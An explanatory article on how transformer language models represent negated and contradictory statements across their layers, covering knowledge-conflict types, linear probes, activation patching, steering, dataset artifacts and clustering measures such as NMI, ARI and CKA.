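# How transformer language models represent contradictory statements across layers

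## What counts as a contradiction, and what a model's layers hold

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns the text into lists of numbers, updates those lists in a stack of layers (32 in Llama3-8B, 96 in GPT-3), and converts the final version into a probability for each possible next word. Anyone with the model's weights can record the numbers after any layer. Researchers do this with texts that contain a negation, contradict themselves, or contradict what the model learned in training, to find out what changes inside the model and at which layer the change appears.

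Many systems now answer from documents that a search engine or a user supplies. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, point out that those documents can be wrong or can disagree with each other, and that the model's own knowledge may be out of date. If a disagreement can be detected in the network's middle layers, software could warn the user before the model produces the first word of its answer.

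Two claims contradict each other when they cannot both be true in the same respect at the same time. This definition is close to Aristotle's wording, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) sets out the two forms of opposition he distinguished under it. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but could both be false, for example if the capital were Seville. Recognizing the contraries also requires knowing that Spain has only one capital, whereas the word "not" is enough to identify the contradictories.

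Research on language counts both forms as contradictions, and usually defines contradiction a little less strictly than logic does. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) defines two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. By that standard, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each might have sold the other a boat. The sentences must also concern the same event or thing, so giving one diameter for Pluto's moon and another for Titan is not a contradiction. Among 131 contradictory pairs that the researchers collected from Wikipedia, newswire and other sources, only 17.6% depended on a negation, while 29% depended on mismatched numbers. Many sentences that contain "not" also contradict nothing.

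### One sentence through the layers

Suppose the prompt is "Madrid is not the capital of Spain. True or false? Answer:". The model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At this stage the vector at "capital" depends only on the token itself and, in some models, its position in the text, so it contains no information about the word "not".

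Every layer then applies an attention block followed by an MLP (a small feed-forward network). The attention block has several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights that add up to 1 over that position and all earlier ones. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from one token to another. Attention is the only way "not" can affect the vector at "capital".

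The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix. One common reading treats this as a lookup, in which each unit of the MLP responds to a particular pattern in the vector, and the stronger the response, the more of its stored vector it adds. If the vector at "Spain" already contains information about "capital of" from earlier tokens, some units might add a vector that favours "Madrid".

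Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole update in two lines. With $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $X_{\leq i}^{l}$ for the vectors at all positions up to $i$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(X_{\leq i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

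(Current models also rescale the vector before each block. The formula leaves that step inside Attn and MLP.) Both lines are additions, so the vector after the last of $L$ layers is the original embedding plus everything that the layers have contributed:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\text{Attn}^{l}(X_{\leq i}^{l-1}) + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})\right]$$

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP units do this, so a trace of a contradiction that is present at layer 14 of a 32-layer model may be gone by layer 30.

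After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the final prompt token (here the colon after "Answer") into one score per word in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a standard function turns them into probabilities. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final prompt token has access to the entire prompt. "Madrid" is the first word, so its vector contains no information from "not" at any layer. Likewise, if a prompt contains two conflicting sentences, the vectors in the earlier sentence can't contain information about the conflict. Studies therefore usually measure at the final prompt token, though some also measure at the tokens where the conflict occurs.

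A hidden state is hard to read because many pieces of information must share the same numbers. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLP units in earlier layers typically outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by 100 to 1. There is therefore no reason to expect a single number to rise when the text contradicts itself.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

Research on "contradiction" in language models covers at least five different situations, which studies often don't distinguish. They are easiest to tell apart when the same fact is used as an example of each.

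| Kind | What the model gets | What clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Negated sentence | "Barcelona is not the capital of Spain." | Nothing: the sentence is true |
| False sentence | "Barcelona is the capital of Spain." | The sentence and the world |
| Context-context conflict | "Madrid is the capital of Spain. Barcelona is the capital of Spain." | Two parts of the prompt |
| Context-memory conflict | A report that Spain's capital is Barcelona, then "What is the capital of Spain?" | The prompt and what the model learned |
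| Intra-memory conflict | "The capital of Spain is", for a model whose training text gave Madrid in some places and Barcelona in others | Two things the model learned |

The division into three kinds of conflict comes from Xu and colleagues, who call context-context conflict "inter-context" conflict. Their scheme doesn't cover a single negated or false sentence. Researchers study those cases separately, in work on whether hidden states separate true statements from false ones.

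A negated sentence can be true or false, but a dataset can accidentally make negation and falsehood coincide. If every false sentence contains "not" and no true one does, a classifier that has only learned to spot the word will appear to detect falsehood. A fair test needs true and false sentences both with and without "not": "Madrid is the capital of Spain", "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" and "Barcelona is not the capital of Spain".

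A false sentence and a context-memory conflict can consist of the same words, but falsehood depends on the world, while a context-memory conflict depends on what a particular model has learned. If Spain moved its capital next year, a true news report about the move would create a context-memory conflict for an older model. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that researchers must select test items that match the knowledge of the model under test, since another model may have learned something else. The task usually differs too, because researchers studying lone false sentences sort hidden states into true and false, whereas a context-memory conflict requires the model to produce one of two answers.

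Results for one kind of contradiction may not carry over to another, because the conflicting claims come from different places. In a context-context conflict, both claims are in the prompt, and attention can bring them together directly. In a context-memory conflict, one claim is stored in the model's weights, and the layers have to retrieve it before the model can compare the two. In an intra-memory conflict, the prompt contains neither claim, so the layers have to retrieve both from the weights. These processes probably don't all happen at the same depth.

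The published depths differ. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, studied context-memory conflict in Llama3-8B. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the hidden states at each layer to tell prompts with conflicting evidence from prompts with agreeing evidence. The probe did no better than chance in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8 of 32, and performed best at layer 14.

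In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) reported a much later layer for intra-memory conflict. They continued training GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training text contained two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as which university the person attended. A control model was trained on the same text without the conflicting duplicates. At each layer, they estimated how uncertain the model was about the next word. Uncertainty fell similarly in both models until layer 40, after which it rose in the model with conflicting memories but kept falling in the control.

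Layer 14 of 32 is a little under halfway up the network, and layer 40 of 48 is more than four fifths of the way. This gap may well reflect a difference between the two kinds of conflict, but the studies used different models and different methods. Some of the gap could come from the methods alone, because a probe can detect a faint trace long before that trace is strong enough to disturb the prediction of the next word.

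Results may not transfer reliably even within one kind of contradiction. Some researchers had identified attention heads that favour the context and others that favour memory. Li and colleagues (2025) found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises their work.

### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

Besides probes and clustering (which groups hidden states by similarity), the studies use two techniques that interfere with the model while it runs and two that translate its vectors into something a person can read.

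Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from another prompt. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of France is" and store the hidden state at the final prompt token after layer 20 of 32. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Spain is", overwrites the hidden state at the same place with the stored one, and lets the remaining 12 layers compute as usual. If the answer changes from Madrid to Paris, the hidden state at layer 20 carried the information that decided the answer. Pham and colleagues score the effect as $\Delta_t = P'_t - P_t$, the probability of a candidate word $t$ after the patch minus its probability before. The same procedure works on smaller parts, such as the output of one attention head. Its weakness is that it needs a second prompt that is similar but free of the conflict. Such a prompt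 is hard to find for conflicting memories, so Pham and colleagues also took the replacement states from the twin model.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs: $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average hidden state over many true sentences minus the average over many false ones. If adding $v$ makes the model more likely to answer "true", the direction has some influence on the answer. JUICE (Li and colleagues, 2025) is a related method that runs the model twice and, on the second run, amplifies the attention heads that contribute most to one of the competing answers. When Pham and colleagues applied it to GPT2-XL, it flipped the model's answer in 96% of the conflicts about invented people and in 78% of conflicts from a dataset of real-world facts.

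The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. It applies the unembedding matrix early and lists the highest-scoring words, which can show, for example, whether "Madrid" already leads at layer 20 of 32 and whether "Barcelona" overtakes it later. The estimates of uncertainty in GPT2-XL came from this technique. Pham and colleagues caution that it is less reliable in early layers. That makes sense, since early layers need not store information in a format the unembedding matrix can decode, and a contradiction may not correspond to any single word.

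A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state (or the output of one block) as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{D} \alpha_i(x)\, f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a fixed vector, and for any given $x$ nearly all the coefficients $\alpha_i(x)$ are zero, which leaves researchers less to inspect. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write that the MLP of a modern model has more than 10,000 units, and an autoencoder can reduce the number of active features to fewer than 100. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the name is their interpretation. The sum of the features also only approximates the original vector.

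### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Information is present at a layer if an outside observer can recover it from the hidden states there. The model uses that information if changing it changes the answer. Probes, clustering and the logit lens test whether information is present, while patching and steering test whether the model uses it.

Zhao and colleagues' best probe detected context-memory conflict with about 90% accuracy, and they conclude that language models have internal mechanisms for identifying conflicts. The result supports only the weaker claim that hidden states differ between prompts with and without a conflict. That difference could come from any consistent feature of the conflicting passages, and the later layers might ignore it.

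Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show that a model can register the word "not" and still prefer the wrong answer. They tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer on 92 to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Yet inserting "not" moved the scores towards the right answer in 95 to 98% of pairs, though often not far enough to make it the preferred one.

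They took this second measurement at the output, so the negation did reach the scores and move them in the right direction, but something else outweighed it. This suggests that a model's use of information is a matter of degree. When they disabled attention from a certain layer onwards, Mistral-7B's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45% to 66%. That is the best result over all possible starting layers, so it probably overstates the improvement somewhat, but it indicates that later attention had been making the right answer less likely.

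An intervention can fail even when the model uses the information it targets. When Pham and colleagues patched the attention output of a single layer in GPT2-XL, even the best layer, 43 of 48, flipped the answer in only 24% of the conflicts about invented people. Patching the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the model's original answer flipped it in 77%. The model was using the information through heads in several layers, so patching any one layer was not enough to change most answers.

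## Detecting a contradiction in a layer with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states. It takes the vector at one token after one layer and returns the probability that the text has some property, such as contradicting itself. The language model's weights do not change. If the probe labels new texts correctly, the property is readable at that layer. Training a separate probe for every layer shows at what depth the property becomes readable.

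A linear probe can fairly easily get a high score, but it is harder to find out what the score measures. Hidden states also reflect a text's length, vocabulary and format, and any of these can correlate with contradiction in a carelessly built dataset.

### Building and training the probe

Researchers start with small families of texts that share a topic and most of their words, some consistent and some not. Four texts about two people's heights make a useful family:

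| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| "Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is shorter than Anna." | Consistent |
| "Anna is shorter than Ben. Ben is taller than Anna." | Consistent |
| "Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Anna." | Inconsistent |
| "Anna is shorter than Ben. Ben is shorter than Anna." | Inconsistent |

Every sentence here appears once under each label, and all four texts have the same length, so neither a single sentence nor the length reveals the label. But both inconsistent texts repeat a word ("taller" or "shorter") and neither consistent text does, so a probe could succeed by detecting repetition. If we add "Anna is taller than Ben. Anna is taller than Carl." (consistent, with repetition) and "Anna is taller than Ben. Anna is shorter than Ben." (inconsistent, without it), repetition alone no longer separates the labels.

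The researcher then runs each text through the model and stores the hidden state at one chosen token, once before the first layer and once after every layer. A 32-layer model gives 33 vectors per text. For each depth $\ell$, the researcher fits a logistic classifier to the vectors $h_\ell$:

$$P(\text{inconsistent} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

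The vector $w_\ell$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, and $b_\ell$ is a constant. The sum $w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell$ is a single number, which $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The probe predicts "inconsistent" when the sum is above zero. The vector $w_\ell$ is a direction in hidden-state space, and the probe divides that space with a flat boundary perpendicular to it.

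Training means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the following quantity small, where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives text $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the text is inconsistent and 0 otherwise:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term keeps the weights small. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this loss for a probe that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The labels $y_i$ come from the researcher. (Unsupervised probes, which do without labels, appear mostly in work on true and false statements.)

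Keeping the weights small matters because a probe usually has more weights than training texts. With 4,096 weights and 200 texts, some flat boundary will almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore score the probe only on texts held out of training. They commonly divide the texts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part.

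The last step is to plot the probe's score against layer depth. If the score first rises above chance at layer 10 of 32, a linear probe can begin to separate the two kinds of text at that layer. The model may have already computed the contradiction in an earlier layer, in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Which token to read

The choice of token can change the probe's accuracy at every layer. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, a probe cannot fully succeed before the word that completes the contradiction.

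Many studies probe the last token of the text, which is usually a punctuation mark. If every text ends in the same full stop, the vectors before the first layer are identical (except in models that add position to the embedding), so the probe's accuracy starts at chance. At a token that varies between texts, the probe can identify the word from its embedding. If some words are more common in one class, this could produce a good score even before the first layer.

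Zhao and colleagues probed the activations at the final prompt token in their study of conflicts with the model's memory. If the prompt ends with a question such as "Is this consistent? Answer:", the later layers at that position probably also contain the answer the model is about to give. A probe there might then be detecting the model's answer, whether or not it is correct, and its accuracy might peak in a later layer than that of a probe at the full stop.

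### Scoring the probe

A probe's accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly, is misleading when one label is more common. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a study of Google's Gemma 3, uses one coherent statement for every four that are contradictory or otherwise problematic. In a test set with that ratio, such as 80 inconsistent texts and 20 consistent ones, a classifier that ignores its input and always answers "inconsistent" would be 80% accurate.

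Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing the accuracy on each label separately and averaging the two. The constant answer is right on 80 of 80 inconsistent texts and 0 of 20 consistent ones:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{80}{80} + \tfrac{0}{20}\right) = 0.50$$

A probe that correctly classifies 72 of the 80 examples with the common label and 14 of the 20 with the rarer one has an accuracy of 86%, only six points better than always predicting the common label. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80, which is a fairer measure of how well it distinguishes the two labels. The imbalance also affects training, since a probe can reduce its loss by predicting the common label more often. The usual fix is to give mistakes on the rarer label more weight.

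Both measures depend on the cut-off at which the probe switches its answer. The AUC avoids this by measuring how often a random inconsistent text gets a higher score than a random consistent one. If three inconsistent texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two consistent ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the inconsistent text has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A probe can have a good AUC but chance accuracy if it ranks the texts well but puts nearly all of them on the same side of the cut-off. This may explain why, in Zhao and colleagues' results, the AUC rises from the first layer onwards while accuracy in the early layers is still at chance.

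### Cues that can fake a good score

In 2018, before anyone was probing large language models for contradictions, researchers found that a dataset can contain strong unintended clues to its labels. They studied datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, the largest of these datasets, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

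Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises they might contradict. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it reached about 53%. The classifier could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts. Many wrote a contradiction by inserting "no" or "nobody", or by saying that the people in the photo were asleep. Workers also often produced a sentence that followed from the caption by deleting words from it, so the length of a hypothesis helped predict its label.

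Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and their classifier beat guessing the most common label on six. In SNLI, they found that all 52 hypotheses with the word "Nobody" were contradictions. Their classifier gained nothing on DPR, where the hypotheses were made by replacing a pronoun in each premise with either the right or the wrong noun, so both labels had nearly the same sentences. This supports building texts in matched families.

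These cues had inflated the scores of the best systems of the time. Gururangan and colleagues retested three of them on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, and the accuracy of the strongest fell from 86.5% to 72.7%. Deleting the easy items from the training data may not solve the problem. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly under the other labels and becomes a cue for those. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead. In MultiNLI that would take a lot of new text, because *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples have a hypothesis that contains a negation word and follows from its premise.

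The problem seems to get worse when a language model writes the texts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the instructions that SNLI's workers received. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86 and 96% on the models' hypotheses and 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Among Mistral's hypotheses that contained "not", 94% were contradictions.

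A prompt's format can reveal its label as fully as its wording can. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B problems from three benchmarks, each testing a different type of reasoning. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark with its own style, so the probe might only have been recognising the benchmark. To control for this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the hidden states from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, then subtracted its predictions from the hidden states. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three types.

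Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from format, which seems too strong. Benchmark and type of reasoning coincided exactly, so subtracting whatever the benchmark predicts also subtracts whatever the type of reasoning predicts, and the score would have dropped to chance under either explanation. They acknowledge that the subtraction may have removed genuine signal. The experiment does show that the perfect score was not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. A study that took its contradictions from one dataset and its consistent texts from another would have the same problem.

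### Ruling out the cues

The simplest check is to train the same kind of classifier on surface features of the text and compare its accuracy with the probe's. These features can be just the number of tokens, or they can be TF-IDF values, which multiply a word's count in the text by the logarithm of $N/n$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text, such as "is", gets a value of zero. If a TF-IDF classifier reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and the probe reaches 0.79, the model's layers add little to what can be predicted from the words alone.

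There is some evidence that probes can detect more than which words are present. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to classify what capability a user's request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on which aspect of the request they classified. However, word-count classifiers are a limited baseline because they ignore word order and the relations between words. In the table of heights, for example, no classifier that adds up a weight for each word can separate the two labels, even though repetition is enough to tell them apart.

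Shared wording between training and test texts needs a different remedy. If a probe trains on two paraphrases of a contradiction and the test set contains a third, it can classify the third correctly from a shared phrase alone. Researchers avoid this by putting each family of texts, meaning every version of a text and its consistent counterpart, on the same side of the split. Lee does this with 17 families of five texts. The number of independent cases is then closer to 17 than to 85, so any score is less certain than it would be with 85 independent texts.

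Label permutation tests whether a probe's score could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the labels within each family, retrains the probe, records its score, and repeats this many times. If $k$ of $N$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels did, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. With 1,999 shuffles and none scoring that high, it is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. This test protects only against chance. A probe that detects only the word "not" will also pass, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to that word as well as their link to contradiction.

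Testing many layers also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. If 35 depths each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 83%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so Lee's 0.0005 becomes 0.0175 over 35 depths. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so this correction is stricter than necessary. It also doesn't adjust the score itself, and the best of 35 scores is probably somewhat too high unless the researcher chose the layer on separate data.

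### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from memorisation. Their main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

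"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task in which each word was assigned a random label. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but could memorise nearly all the random labels, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

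Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would raise the probe's accuracy even if that layer didn't represent grammar any better. For the same reason, the layer where a contradiction probe scores highest may not be the one that best represents contradiction.

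Control tasks have drawn several objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that predicting fixed random labels is a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probe read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how short a code for the labels can be, given the hidden states. A probe that needs a lot of complexity to reach its accuracy gets a longer code, which counts as a worse result.

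A more basic difficulty for contradictions is that it is unclear how to build a control task for a property of whole sentences, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*. Words recur, so each can be given a random label, but a contradictory text typically appears only once. Holding out whole families serves much of the same purpose, because wording memorised in training helps the probe less on a family it was not trained on.

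### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass all of these tests and still detect something the model doesn't use, because, as Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe separately from the language model. He, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied and so couldn't help with the task, but probes could still recover the property.

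Whether it matters that the model uses the information a probe detects depends on the probe's purpose. Software that warns users about conflicting documents only needs the probe to detect contradictions reliably, even if later layers ignore that information. Explaining why the model gave a particular answer requires evidence that the model used the information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, get such evidence by removing a property and watching what happens to the model's predictions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how they did it: they found the property's direction with a linear probe and took it out of the hidden states. For a single direction $w$, the operation is

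$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

After this step, $w \cdot h' = 0$, so the probe returns the same probability for every text. If a newly trained probe finds the property along another direction, the researcher has to repeat the step until no linear probe succeeds. The remaining layers then run as usual.

Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the representations of BERT, an early transformer, and found that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with how much its removal hurt the predictions. But Belinkov also cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models do tend to make predictions that agree with a property when it is easy to extract, as measured by code length. Probe scores may therefore give some evidence of whether a model uses a property, but not enough to replace the intervention.

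Suppose a model calls "Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Anna." contradictory, but stops doing so when a researcher removes the probe's direction at layer 18 of 32. This suggests that later layers use information along that direction. That information might still be about repetition rather than contradiction, if the probe's training data didn't separate the two. Removing any direction might also disrupt the model enough to change its answer, so researchers compare the result with the effect of removing random directions.

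Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B along the direction from one type of reasoning to another, then compared the result with steering at the same strength along 20 random directions. With the chosen direction, the model solved 40% of problems that it had previously got wrong. The random directions averaged 31.7%, and five of them did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or 0.286. They interpreted this as showing no functional link between the direction and the model's reasoning, but the test had at most 15 problems, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

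## Measuring how representations regroup from layer to layer

Clustering the hidden states at each layer shows whether the groups of similar states change from layer to layer. Unlike a linear probe, it does not require the researcher to label a property in advance. If sentences about Spain cluster together in early layers and negated sentences cluster together in later layers, negation has replaced topic as the largest difference between the hidden states.

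"Stable across depth" can mean several things. It can mean that the same texts stay grouped together from one layer to the next, that each text keeps the same nearest neighbours, or that each text's vector keeps its direction. It can also mean that the model produces almost the same output after a researcher removes a layer or swaps it with another. A representation can be stable in one sense and unstable in the others, so each sense needs its own measure.

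### Comparing the groups at two layers

The eight statements below cover two topics and two polarities (affirmative and negated), with two statements for each combination.

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "Madrid is the capital of Spain." "Paris is the capital of France." | "Madrid is not the capital of Spain." "Paris is not the capital of France." |
| Animals | "A frog is an amphibian." "A trout is a fish." | "A frog is not an amphibian." "A trout is not a fish." |

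A common algorithm for grouping hidden states is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. For example, with $k=2$ it might separate statements about capitals from statements about animals at layer 10 of 32, and affirmative from negated statements at layer 20.

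Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much an item's group at one layer reveals about its group at the other. Write $p(c)$ for the share of items in group $c$ at the first layer, $p(d)$ for the share in group $d$ at the second, and $p(c,d)$ for the share in both:

$$\text{NMI}(C,D) = \frac{I(C,D)}{\big(H(C)+H(D)\big)/2}$$

$$I(C,D)=\sum_{c,d} p(c,d)\log_2\frac{p(c,d)}{p(c)\,p(d)}, \qquad H(C)=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

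$H$ is the uncertainty about which group a random item belongs to, and $I$ is how much knowing the item's group in the other grouping reduces that uncertainty. Identical groupings have an NMI of 1. In the example, $H$ is 1 bit at both layers, because each has two groups of four. Each topic group splits evenly between the polarity groups, so every $p(c,d)$ is 2/8 = 0.25, which equals $p(c)\,p(d)$ = 0.5 × 0.5. Every logarithm is therefore $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the NMI is 0.

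The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of items instead. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $A$ and $B$ the numbers that share a group at the first and second layer, and $S$ the number that share a group at both:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/N}{(A+B)/2 - AB/N}$$

The term $AB/N$ is the value of $S$ that chance would produce, on average, with groups of these sizes. Eight statements make 28 pairs. A group of four contains 6 pairs, so $A$ and $B$ are both 12. Only statements with the same topic and the same polarity stay together, so $S$ is 4:

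$$\frac{4 - 12\cdot 12/28}{12 - 12\cdot 12/28} = \frac{4-5.14}{12-5.14} = -0.17$$

The result is negative because slightly fewer pairs stay together than a random regrouping would leave.

Now suppose that only "A trout is not a fish" changes group, joining the capitals, so groups of 4 and 4 become 3 and 5. The capitals keep their 6 pairs and the remaining animals keep 3, so $S$ is 9. $A$ is still 12, and $B$ is 3 + 10 = 13:

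$$\frac{9 - 12\cdot 13/28}{12.5 - 12\cdot 13/28} = \frac{9-5.57}{12.5-5.57} = 0.49$$

Only one of the eight statements has changed cluster, but the ARI has fallen by half because that statement is no longer grouped with three others and is now grouped with four new ones. The NMI is 0.56. With so few items, moving a single borderline vector can look like a major reorganisation.

The ARI is also corrected for chance agreement, while the NMI is not. There are 35 ways to split eight statements into two groups of four. Across all of them, the ARI with the topic grouping averages exactly 0, but the NMI averages 0.11. The gap grows with the number of groups. If an algorithm put each statement in its own group, the grouping would contain no information about topic, but its NMI with the topic grouping would be 0.5 and its ARI would be 0. An NMI from few items and many groups is therefore hard to interpret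 unless the researcher also reports its value for random groupings.

### Distances, neighbours and directions

Even when the NMI is 0, the hidden states at layer 20 may still encode topic. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, the first for topic and the second for polarity. At layer 10 the statements lie at (±3, ±1), so topic makes the larger difference and k-means groups by topic. At layer 20 they lie at (±1, ±3), and k-means groups by polarity. A linear probe could read both properties perfectly at both layers. Clustering reflects only the largest difference, but a probe can also find smaller ones, so it is worth using both on contradictions.

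The silhouette score measures how clearly a given set of groups stands out at one layer. For each item, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Scores near 1 mean the groups are tight and well separated, and scores near 0 mean they overlap. The researcher can supply the groups instead of letting an algorithm find them. In the two-number example, grouping by topic scores 0.78 at layer 10 and grouping by polarity scores 0.04. At layer 20, grouping by topic scores 0.04 and grouping by polarity scores 0.78.

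Neighbourhood overlap compares two layers without sorting the items into groups. It takes each item's $k$ nearest neighbours at one layer and computes the share that are also among its $k$ nearest at the other. With $k=3$ and only seven other statements, random neighbours would overlap by 3/7, or 0.43, on average, so scores on this measure also need to be compared with chance.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the pairs of items at once. Its basic idea is older than language models. Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, describe the version that neuroscientists use to compare brain scans with computer models: record how similar every pair of stimuli is in each system, then correlate the two tables of similarities. For CKA, the table at a layer holds the dot products between all the hidden states, $K = HH^{\top}$, where each row of $H$ is one item. With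 $L$ for the same table at another layer:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly the entries of the two tables vary together after centring. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements have the same shape.

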